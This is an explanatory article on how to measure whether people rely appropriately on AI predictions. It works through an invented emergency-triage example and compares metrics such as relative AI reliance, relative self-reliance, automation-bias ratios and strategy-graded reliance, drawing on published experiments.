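# Appropriate reliance on AI predictions: choosing between human judgement and a model case by case

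## What it means to rely on an AI prediction

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's prediction when it is a better guide than one's own judgement, and following one's own judgement otherwise. The term is used in research on AI-assisted decisions. It applies wherever a person and a model each make a prediction about the same case and the person makes the final decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives breast cancer screening and lending as examples.

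Such arrangements are used in the hope that person and model together will do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Experiments have often failed to find it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, cite several studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone. In those studies, people must have lost more by rejecting good predictions than they gained by rejecting bad ones. People also accept AI predictions that are wrong, so telling them to defer more often would not fully solve the problem.

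### One decision, step by step

A nurse in an emergency department might have to label each arriving patient urgent or not urgent. He looks at the patient, asks a few questions and chooses a label. Then a screen shows the label that a model has computed from the patient's age, pulse, temperature and complaint. If the two labels differ, he keeps his own or takes the model's, and the department acts on the one he enters. The hospital may find out days later whether the patient needed urgent care, or it may never find out, for instance if the patient goes home and falls ill in another town.

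Each patient is a case, meaning one thing to predict and whatever information comes with it. The correct answer for the case is the ground truth, and a prediction is a claim about what the ground truth is. A diagnosis counts as a prediction here, even though the disease is already present. Guo and colleagues write $y$ for the ground truth, $y^H$ for the prediction the human makes before seeing the AI's, $y^{AI}$ for the AI's prediction and $a$ for the final decision. They also distinguish a human recommender, an AI recommender and a decision-maker who picks between the two recommendations. The nurse is both recommender and decision-maker, so he has the awkward job of weighing his own prediction as if it came from a colleague.

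Some decisions have no ground truth in this sense. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people select among AI advisors, notes that personal and moral questions may have no single objectively correct answer. In such cases, an observer can still see whether a person follows the AI's advice but cannot check whether following it was correct.

A loss measures how bad a prediction was compared with the ground truth. For labels, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss over many cases is then the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is the share of right ones. This loss treats all mistakes alike, which an emergency department is unlikely to want. It might count leaving an urgent patient in the waiting room as ten times as bad as rushing a healthy one through, and then the more accurate of two predictors can have the higher average loss. For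 numerical predictions, such as the length of a hospital stay, a common loss is the distance from the true value, or the square of that distance. Guo and colleagues use a scoring rule, which is the same idea with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.

Suppose the hospital has seen 100 patients and has learned the ground truth for all of them. The figures are invented.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
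|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Nurse wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The nurse alone is 70% accurate and the AI 80%. Because there are only two labels, the nurse and the AI give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree on the 60 patients both got right and the 10 both got wrong, and disagree on the remaining 30. With more labels, they could both be wrong and still disagree. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 participants classified fictitious patients as having a common cold, influenza or dengue fever with an AI's help. If a participant picked influenza for a dengue patient and the AI predicted a cold, they would disagree and both be wrong.

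### Why agreement reveals nothing about reliance

Reliance is acting on a prediction. When the human's first prediction differs from the AI's, following the AI's in the final decision is AI reliance, and following one's own is self-reliance. The predictions must differ because otherwise we can't tell from the final decision which one the human acted on. For the 70 patients on whom the nurse and the AI agree, he may have deferred to the AI completely or never looked at the screen.

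Researchers nevertheless often count how many final decisions match the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this "agreement fraction" in eight of them. In the example, a nurse who ignored the AI for every patient would still match it 70 times out of 100. If he ignored a model that agreed with him less often, the figure would fall even though his behaviour had not changed. The agreement fraction therefore depends both on how often the person's own judgement matches the AI's and on what the person does when the two differ.

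Guo and colleagues avoid this by defining reliance over the disagreement cases alone. Their reliance level, or reliance rate, is

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^H],$$

the probability that the final decision is the AI's prediction, given that the AI's prediction differs from the human's. For the nurse the denominator is 30 patients, not 100.

Schemmer and colleagues reach the same restriction by listing the possibilities. The human's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight sequences. They drop the four in which the advice confirms the human's first decision. When all three answers are the same, nobody can objectively measure whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. When the human and the AI start from the same wrong answer but the final decision is right, they attribute the improvement to collaboration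 rather than reliance.

Dropping the cases where the person and the AI agree can miss some reliance, because agreement can affect a person even when it leaves the label unchanged. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work reporting that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning. If the nurse is uneasy about one of the 10 patients that he and the AI both got wrong, but lets the matter go when the screen shows the same label as his, he has relied on the AI in the ordinary sense. Comparing his first and last labels will not reveal this, so a hospital worried about such patients would need other evidence, such as how long he went on examining them.

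### Answering first, or seeing the AI's answer at once

Identifying the cases where a person and an AI disagree requires recording the person's prediction before showing them the AI's. The human-first procedure does this by having the person decide, receive the AI's advice and decide again. In the concurrent procedure, the person sees the case and the AI's prediction together and decides once. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the human-first procedure or a longer version of it, and 4 used the concurrent one (the categories overlap). These counts are weak evidence about hospital or office software, because the review covered only experiments designed to measure appropriate reliance, and most measures of it require an initial answer from the person.

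Without that first answer, the record doesn't show whether the AI caused a mistake. Suppose the nurse sees "not urgent" on the screen at the same moment as he sees the patient, enters "not urgent", and the patient turns out to have needed urgent care. The AI may have led him away from a correct judgement, or he might have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters greatly from an ethical point of view. An experimenter can have a separate group of nurses label the same patients without the AI, but comparing the groups gives averages, not what this nurse would have done with this patient.

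Guo and colleagues have further reasons for assuming that people make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. This order excludes participants who simply adopt whatever the AI predicts and participants who never look at its prediction. In either case, it is hard to describe reliance as a choice. An analyst can also use the initial human predictions to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same information, and compare the real decisions with that benchmark.

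The first answer is not always as independent as the procedure requires. After registering their study plan, von Felten and colleagues observed that repeated contact with the AI could influence participants' estimates on new cases before they saw any advice, so they added the trial number to their analysis to track this change. One of their two models was trained on data with too many dengue cases. A participant who has repeatedly seen this model predict dengue may already have dengue in mind when they see the next patient. Their first answer then agrees with the AI's, and the reliance rate does not capture the influence. Researchers can avoid this by collecting all the first answers before showing any advice. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues sketch as an illustration, participants predict whether each of 20 defendants will be re-arrested, and go through the same 20 again with the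 AI only after finishing the whole set.

Answering first may also change how much people rely on the AI, because someone who has already committed to a label has an answer to defend. Reliance rates from human-first experiments may therefore be a poor guide to workplaces where the software displays its prediction as soon as the file opens.

### Trust is something else

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as a behaviour. It connects the two through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Workload or a person's confidence in their own skill can change their reliance without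 changing their trust. Other papers, including *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, describe trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Willingness is closer to action than an attitude is, but a person can be willing to follow advice and still not follow it.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the advisor but decides that taking the advice is their best option. A nurse may likewise follow a model he does not trust because his only alternative on a crowded night is to guess. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. The nurse could also trust the model in general but overrule it for a patient whose lips are turning blue, if the model has no input for lip colour.

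Questionnaires about attitudes are weak evidence of what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI were more likely to follow its advice. But the correlation between self-reported reliance and how often participants used the AI's explanation to make the final decision was only 0.26, so self-reports accounted for about 7% of the variation in that use. Raees and Papangelis add that people can express high trust in a system that agrees with them, with no objective sign that they rely on it appropriately.

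### Where the idea comes from

In 1997, before present-day AI, Parasuraman and Riley published a paper on the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. They defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch an automated function on or off. Misuse meant relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor the machine badly or biases their decisions. Disuse meant neglecting automation that could have helped. They blamed much of it on false alarms, because designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the people around it will then perform.

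Lee and See adopted the terms misuse and disuse and treated both as inappropriate reliance. Their examples of misuse included pilots who trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours. For disuse, they cited paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. As a remedy, they proposed calibrating people's trust to match what the automation can do. They also wanted trust to be specific, so that it would track the capability of a particular function as it changed from moment to moment.

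Much of this work concerned machines that people engage or disengage, a picture that Lee and See themselves called a simplification. For such a machine, it may be enough to decide once whether to rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues describe an example discussed in the automation literature in which a system is 99% reliable and a human performs at 50%, so it is appropriate to always rely on the system. A triage model makes a new prediction for every patient, so the nurse has to decide each time whether to follow it, and knowing whether following the model is generally a good idea no longer settles what he should do for a particular patient.

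The human-first procedure has a separate origin, in psychology. Since the 1990s psychologists have studied advice using the judge-advisor system, an experimental design in which a "judge" makes an estimate, receives an advisor's estimate and then gives a final answer. A thesis chapter, *Context of advice*, gives the total value of the coins in a jar as a typical question. It also describes egocentric discounting, in which judges give advice less weight relative to their own opinion than a normative standard prescribes. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, covered 143 studies, 82% of which used laboratory experiments. Participants in the typical experiment respond within minutes to the opinion of an anonymous peer, cannot choose whether to receive it, and often have nothing at stake beyond a payment for performance.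 These conditions are quite different from those in a hospital. The design is still easy to apply to machine advice, and Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, used it to compare advice from algorithms, from human experts and from systems that integrate the two.

When a judge estimates the value of coins in a jar, the experimenter can measure how far advice moves the estimate. For example, a judge who guessed 20 euros and then hears 30 might answer 24. The nurse has to enter "urgent" or "not urgent", so the experimenter can tell from his final label only whether he switched.

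## Over-reliance and under-reliance judged by the outcome

If the hospital later learns what was wrong with a patient, it can grade the nurse's decision to switch labels or keep his own. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, people should accept the AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is incorrect. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Only the outcome counts, so a nurse who follows a model with an excellent record has over-relied if the model turns out to be wrong about that patient, even if he had no way of knowing. Whether this is a fair way to grade him is a separate dispute.

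The definition leaves unclear whether a person counts as accepting advice that matches the answer they had already given. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of scoring such cases in the experiments they reviewed, which they called the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

### Eight sequences, three scores

The table shows how each view scores the eight possible sequences of first label, AI label and final label, with counts from the invented example of 100 patients. The nurse switches to the AI's label for 15 of the 20 patients whom only the AI labelled correctly, and for 6 of the 10 whom only he labelled correctly. He keeps his label when the AI agrees with him.

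| First label | AI | Final label | Patients | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | over-reliance | not scored | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate | not scored | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | 15 | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
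| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not scored | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 60 | appropriate | not scored | beneficial reliance |

Researchers who use the traditional view ignore the first label. They count over-reliance when the AI and the final label are both wrong, and under-reliance when the AI is right and the final label is wrong. They count every case with a correct final label as appropriate reliance, so the share of appropriate reliance equals final accuracy, which is 79% for this nurse.

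The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who score only the four sequences in which the AI contradicts the person's first answer. Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view in 2023, and it covers all eight sequences. In the dominance view, "beneficial" and "detrimental" indicate whether the final answer was right, while "over-reliance" means any switch to the AI's answer, including one that corrects a mistake. The nurse's decisions include 6 cases of over-reliance under the appropriateness view and 21 under the dominance view.

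The views differ most over the ten patients whom the nurse and the AI both got wrong, who account for half of the AI's errors. Under the traditional view, a colleague who gave the same first labels but never looked at the AI's predictions would still be over-relying on the AI for those ten, because his final labels and the AI's are both wrong. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call this confusion of reliance with overlap the main problem with the traditional view.

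### Two rates for two kinds of disagreement

Schemmer and colleagues turn their four outcomes into two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of correct advice that a person takes after starting out wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of incorrect advice that a person rejects after starting out right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}.$$

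Each term is 1 or 0 for case $i$. $\text{CA}_i$ is 1 if the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, and $\text{CAIR}_i$ (correct AI reliance) is 1 if, in such a case, the person's final answer was correct. $\text{IA}_i$ is 1 if the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, and $\text{CSR}_i$ (correct self-reliance) is 1 if, in such a case, the final answer was still correct.

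The nurse has a RAIR of 15/20 = 0.75 and an RSR of 4/10 = 0.40. His colleague who never looks at the screen has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, so the rates describe him accurately, unlike the traditional view. Someone who always adopts the AI's label has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Schemmer and colleagues call a score of 1 on both rates optimal, but they doubt that anyone will reach it in practice because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

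Papers that report "over-reliance" as a percentage may use different denominators. The nurse ends up with the AI's label on 16 of the 20 patients the AI got wrong, or 80%. He abandons a correct label for 6 of the 10 patients in the RSR denominator, or 60%. The formula in an appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides those 6 patients by all 30 disagreement cases, which gives 20%.

Users of the dominance view compare odds instead of reporting rates. In the notation that Casolin and colleagues give for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine into error,

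$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{DOR}}{N-\text{DOR}} \cdot \frac{N-\text{BSR}}{\text{BSR}},$$

where DOR is the number of cases of detrimental over-reliance, BSR the number of cases of beneficial self-reliance and $N$ the total number of cases. For the nurse this is (6/94) × (96/4), or about 1.5. A value above 1 means that wrong advice misled him more often than he resisted it. A matching ratio for correct advice compares wrongly keeping one's own answer with rightly switching. His is about 0.3, so he took most of the correct advice that he needed.

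In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) prefer these ratios partly because they use every case, which they say can reduce statistical uncertainty. The gain looks small. Adding 1,000 patients on whom the nurse and the AI agree would lower his automation bias only from 1.53 to 1.50, and the estimate would still depend on what he did with the same ten patients.

### Accepting 16 of 20 errors and still deferring too little

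The nurse's final labels are right for 79% of the patients: the 60 whom he and the AI both got right, the 15 for whom he accepted the AI's correction and the 4 for whom he rejected its bad advice. He accepted 16 of the AI's 20 errors, and a manager who saw only that figure would probably tell him to overrule the AI more often.

But if the nurse had never overruled the AI, he would have scored 80%. He kept his own label against the AI's nine times, and the AI was right in five of those cases. Always following the AI would have meant accepting all 20 of its errors, the worst possible result on that measure, yet he would have labelled one more patient correctly. Ten of the 16 errors he did accept were mistakes he had also made before seeing the AI's label, so he could have avoided them only by abandoning a label that he and the AI shared.

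Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for beating the AI, assuming that nothing changes in the cases where person and AI agree:

$$\text{RSR} \times \text{IA} > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times \text{CA},$$

with IA and CA now standing for the totals. The left side is the number of AI errors that the person prevents, and the right side is the number of correct predictions that the person throws away. The nurse prevents 4 and throws away 5. He could pass the test by resisting bad advice for two more patients or by accepting good advice for two more. Neither rate on its own shows which remedy he needs, and separating how often he follows the AI from which cases he follows it on takes a different calculation.

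Schemmer and colleagues also use a pass-or-fail definition, under which reliance is appropriate only if the assisted person outperforms both the unassisted person and the AI. The nurse fails this test by two patients. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a paper about language models, some researchers don't measure over-reliance or under-reliance and check only whether people do better with the AI than alone. The nurse easily passes this easier test, with 79% when assisted and 70% alone.

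### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues used the two rates in an online experiment on whether explanations help people rely on an AI appropriately. They recruited 200 people and analysed data from 199. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake, then saw the AI's prediction and could change the answer. The reviews came from a data set of 400 genuine reviews and 400 invented by crowd workers. One group of 100 people saw only the prediction, while the other 99 also saw the words that had most influenced it highlighted in the text. Participants earned 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each correct decision.

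The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose equal numbers of its correct and incorrect predictions, so it was right on only half of the reviews that participants saw. This gave the researchers enough bad advice to study. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews but none during the main task, and they heard nothing specific about the AI's accuracy.

| | Prediction only | With highlighted words |
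|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The highlighted words raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). The difference in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). After advice, accuracy rose by 2.45 points in the group with highlights and fell by 1.56 points in the group without them, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Neither group passed the researchers' test of appropriate reliance, because neither was significantly more accurate with the AI than alone.

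In the prediction-only group, participants accepted wrong advice 28.13% of the time (an RSR of 71.87%) and correct advice 29.59% of the time. People who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have produced almost the same figures. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the group was reluctant to switch, and there is hardly any sign that it could tell good advice from bad. With highlighted words, participants accepted wrong advice 30.55% of the time and correct advice 38.87% of the time, a clearer difference.

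The researchers also took the low RAIR to show "a severe share of under-reliance", which is correct if reliance is judged by outcome. But the participants alone were slightly more accurate than the AI on the selected reviews, so following it every time would have made their results worse. The researchers acknowledge that making people answer first may have anchored them to their own answers and lowered RAIR.

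Casolin and colleagues did not find the benefit of highlighting in an experiment with 274 participants. They compared participants who saw highlighted features, similar examples or both with a control group that received advice without explanations, and found no evidence that any of these explanations improved any form of reliance. Explanations that contained examples were associated with more reliance on incorrect advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

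### What random switching would score

The hotel experiment suggests checking any pair of rates by adding them. Someone who follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, will on average have a RAIR equal to that share and an RSR equal to 1 minus that share, so the two add up to 1. The nurse's rates add up to 1.15, somewhat better than switching at random, while the prediction-only group's add up to 1.01, about the same as random.

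*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of reliance on language models, divides the rate of accepting correct advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. A ratio of 1 is chance, and the nurse scores 0.75/0.60 = 1.25. The ratio can be misleadingly high for people who rarely switch. If the nurse had switched in only two of the 30 disagreements, both times correctly, the denominator would have been zero and the ratio would have had no finite value, even though his accuracy would have been only 72%.

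Psychologists have an older tool for the same problem. In signal detection theory, a hit is a correct "yes" and a false alarm is a mistaken one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, which makes the hit rate RAIR and the false-alarm rate 1 − RSR in the nurse's case. The standard measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

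where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A second quantity, response bias, captures how ready someone is to accept advice of either kind. The nurse's $d'$ is about 0.42, where 0 is chance. The averages from the hotel experiment give about 0.04 without highlighted words and 0.23 with them.

The same paper also gives a way to estimate these rates when nobody recorded a first answer. The method compares people who saw the advice with a control group who did not, and divides the difference between the two groups' average decisions by the largest difference possible. If 60% of the control group and 80% of the advised group answer correctly when the AI is right, advice has closed half of the gap between 60% and 100%, so the group's hit rate is 0.5.

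Chance also matters because each ratio is calculated from only some of the cases. The nurse saw 100 patients, but his RSR depends on ten of them, and one different decision would move it by 0.10. In the hotel experiment, a participant's RAIR and RSR each depended on roughly four reviews, assuming first answers were about equally good whether or not the AI was right. Averages over a hundred people can still be informative, but one person's scores are very weak evidence about that person.

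### Shared errors and costly errors

The main advantage of RAIR and RSR over the traditional scores is that they separate correcting a mistake from merely agreeing. They do this by leaving out every case in which the person and the AI are both wrong. With more than two labels, this excludes some real disagreements, such as when the person diagnoses the dengue patient with influenza and the AI predicts a cold. If the person then switches to a cold, they have relied on the AI, but neither rate counts the case. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* includes such cases by counting it as over-reliance when a person takes advice that makes their answer worse or fails to improve it.

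Campagner and colleagues try to get information from cases where the person and the AI agree by asking how confident people are before and after the advice. They give credit when confidence rises in a shared correct answer or falls in a shared wrong one. They then subtract the score expected by chance if the person's decisions and the AI's were independent and confidence was equally likely to go up or down. The corrected score was negative in three of four medical studies, which, taken at face value, means that clinicians relied on the AI less appropriately than chance. The scoring may partly explain this result, because a radiologist who is already fully confident in a correct diagnosis cannot become more confident when the AI agrees, so she gets no credit even though nothing went wrong.

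RAIR also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. The nurse's RAIR is 0.75 whether the five patients for whom he rejected correct advice were all urgent or all healthy. If missing an urgent patient again counts ten times as much as rushing a healthy one through, his weighted errors on those five would total 50 in the first case and 5 in the second.

Numerical predictions raise a further difficulty, because an estimate is rarely exactly right. Researchers usually measure the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. If a judge estimates that a jar holds 20 euros, then moves to 24 after hearing advice of 30, the weight is 0.4 whether or not the move helped. The move cuts the error from 6 to 2 if the jar holds 26 euros, but raises it from 1 to 3 if the jar holds 21.

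### Who and what researchers have measured

Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 used the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view, so two papers may not mean the same thing by over-reliance.

Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 experiments. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Thirteen reported over-reliance as a separate measure, but only eight reported under-reliance. This imbalance matters because a change that reduces one often increases the other, so an experiment that measures only over-reliance can make a change look better than it is. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance compared with one that recommended an answer, but it increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly.

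Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, with about 309 participants on average, and in nearly half of the experiments the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. These experiments can show how people who know little about a task respond to advice, but they are weaker evidence of how a nurse who has assessed thousands of patients would respond.

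The four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed help fill this gap. They included more than 300 clinicians and trainees, although three used simulated AI and all took place outside routine care. In one, 12 radiologists diagnosed 120 knee scans. They were 79% accurate before seeing advice from a simulated AI that was 80% accurate. Their automation bias ratio was only 0.02, so wrong advice hardly ever misled them. The matching ratio for correct advice was 6.94, so when they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own diagnosis. They switched to the AI's answer in 3% of all cases. In the largest study, 274 specialists and trainees assessed endoscopy videos. The ratios were 0.21 for wrong advice and 1.90 for correct advice, so these clinicians also lost more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

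## Judging reliance by what could be known at the time

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that judging the nurse's reliance by the outcome measures his luck as well as his judgement. They call the usual definition outcome-graded reliance and propose strategy-graded reliance instead. Under this definition, a person relies appropriately by following the AI when its expected result is better than their own, and by keeping their own answer otherwise. Over-reliance means following the AI when its expected result is worse, and under-reliance means rejecting it when its expected result is better.

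### Two applicants with the same file

Fok and Weld's first premise is that we should judge a choice by the information available when someone made it. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky outcome. They also imagine two loan applicants whose applications are identical. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. If we judge by outcome, the loan officer should have followed the AI's advice for the first applicant and rejected it for the second. But any rule that uses only the applications will get one of them wrong, unless it chooses at random and happens to be right about both.

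Real applicants are rarely identical, and an officer who has met both may have noticed something the forms leave out. If so, she has more information than the AI, and it is fair to judge her on what she noticed.

Fok and Weld judge a choice by its expected performance before the outcome is known, which is the average result over many cases that look the same to the person choosing. They conclude that the best strategy is to rely on human judgement or the model, whichever is more likely to be right.

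That conclusion holds only if all mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose the nurse labels a patient urgent, the model's label is "not urgent", and he thinks the model has an 80% chance of being right. If missing an urgent patient does 10 units of harm and rushing a non-urgent one through does 1, following the model has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while keeping his own label has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so he should keep his label even though it is probably wrong.

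In Fok and Weld's clearest example where all mistakes are equally bad, the human has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999%. Someone unsure of the answer should follow the AI, because over 100,000 cases it would make about one mistake and the human about 40,000. If the AI happens to be wrong this time, following it is inappropriate under outcome grading but appropriate under strategy grading.

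Expected performance also shows how much a bad choice matters. Guo and colleagues complain that outcome grading treats a mistaken choice between two nearly equal advisors like one between two very unequal advisors. Picking a 50% advisor over a 51% one lowers expected accuracy by only one percentage point, whereas picking the 60% human over the 99.999% AI lowers it by about 40.

### Perfect reliance, different results

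In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with the help of an AI that is only 10% accurate. Working alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake 50%. The AI's explanations let both of them recognise every correct answer, so they accept those and solve the other 90% of images themselves. Their expected accuracies are

$$\text{Avery: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82, \qquad \text{Blake: } 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

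Both rely on the AI almost perfectly if we judge by outcome. Rejecting a wrong prediction counts as appropriate even when the person replaces it with another wrong answer, as Blake does for 45% of the images.

Fok and Weld present this as a weakness of outcome grading, but strategy grading has the same weakness. Avery and Blake always follow whoever has the better expected result, so they get full marks for strategy too. Neither definition measures how good the available predictions were. If Blake's employer wants fewer mistakes, it should teach Blake to classify images, because Blake's use of the AI can't be improved. Fok and Weld recommend overall performance as the better objective for evaluating a person and an AI working together.

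### What the expectation can rest on

The expected result depends on what the person choosing knows. Fok and Weld list four possibilities. The person may know only the past performance of the human and the AI, or may also know the features of the case, the AI's answer for that case, or its explanation.

Past performance alone can never produce better results than the better advisor. A person who knows only that the AI is right with probability $A$ and the human with probability $H$ has no reason to treat one case differently from another. They can follow the AI always, never, or in some arbitrary share $q$ of cases, which gives an expected accuracy of

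$$qA + (1-q)H.$$

This is a weighted average of $A$ and $H$, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the nurse is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, following the model for every second patient would give 75% accuracy on average. The best available policy is to follow the model every time.

Deliberating without useful information can be even worse if it takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, posted online in 2013) gives an example from an earlier generation of decision aids, in which the aid is right 70% of the time and the person alone 60%. The person accepts half of the advice at random, and after rejecting advice has so little time left that their own accuracy falls to 40%. Overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, worse than either alone. If the person instead accepts 70% of the correct advice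 and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is still below the aid's 70%.

The features of a case can help a person judge whether to rely on the model. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail on snowy landscapes. An experienced photographer overrides it when she sees snow and leaves it on otherwise.

The AI's own answer can also be informative, because many models make one kind of mistake more often than another. Suppose that the 30 disagreements between the nurse and the model divide as follows, and that he knows this pattern from past records:

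| Model's label | Model right | Nurse right |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 14 | 1 |
| Not urgent | 6 | 9 |

The nurse should follow the model when its label is "urgent" and keep his own label when the model's is "not urgent". He then gets 14 + 9 = 23 of the disagreements right. With the 60 patients that he and the model both labelled correctly, his accuracy is 83%. Under outcome grading, he would still have one case of over-reliance and six of under-reliance. All seven are mistakes, but with only this information he could not have avoided them without making more.

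Fok and Weld think an explanation rarely adds anything to the AI's answer unless it helps the person check that answer. Their list leaves out a source that Lehner and colleagues include, a person's sense of their own ability on the case at hand. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, a person would solve 600 alone and the aid would solve 700. Before starting each problem, the person predicts whether they will succeed, is right 70% of the time, and uses the aid whenever they expect to fail. They solve 420 problems themselves and hand over 460, made up of 180 they could have solved and 280 they would have failed. The aid gets 322 of those right. The total is 742, better than the aid's 700, although the person knows nothing about where the aid goes wrong. The calculation assumes that the aid does equally well on problems the person finds easy and hard.

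### Following an 80% accurate AI 80% of the time

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) criticises a standard it describes as widely accepted, that reliance should match accuracy. Under this standard, if an AI is right 80% of the time, an expert should rely on it in about 80% of cases.

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the person cannot tell one case from another. Always following the AI scores 80%. A person who follows a random 80% of its answers and reverses the rest is right when they follow a correct answer or reverse a wrong one:

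$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

Matching therefore costs 12 percentage points. More generally, if the AI is right with probability $p$ and the person follows a random share $r$ of its answers, their expected accuracy is

$$rp + (1-r)(1-p) = (1-p) + r(2p-1).$$

For any AI that is right more than half the time, this rises steadily with $r$, so the person should follow every answer.

The same mistake occurs in simpler experiments, where psychologists call it probability matching. If one button pays out on 70% of trials and another on 30%, a participant who divides their choices in those proportions wins only 58% of the time, while one who always presses the better button wins 70%. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives this calculation.

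Following an AI as often as it is right does not ensure that a person follows it in the right cases. A perfect chooser would end up with an 80% accurate AI's answer in 80% of cases, but only by knowing which answers are wrong, and a person cannot learn that by aiming for 80%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who follows it 66.7% of the time. The person's accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they reject. If both rates are 80%, the range is 60% to 100%.

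The nurse would lose less than 12 points by matching, because he would replace the model's labels with his own instead of reversing them blindly. If he followed the model in a random 80% of the 30 disagreements, he would expect to get 78 of the 100 patients right, against 80 if he always followed it. How often he should follow the model depends on what he knows. If he knows only the overall track records, he should follow it in every disagreement. If he also knows how the model's mistakes divide between the two labels, he should follow it in half of them.

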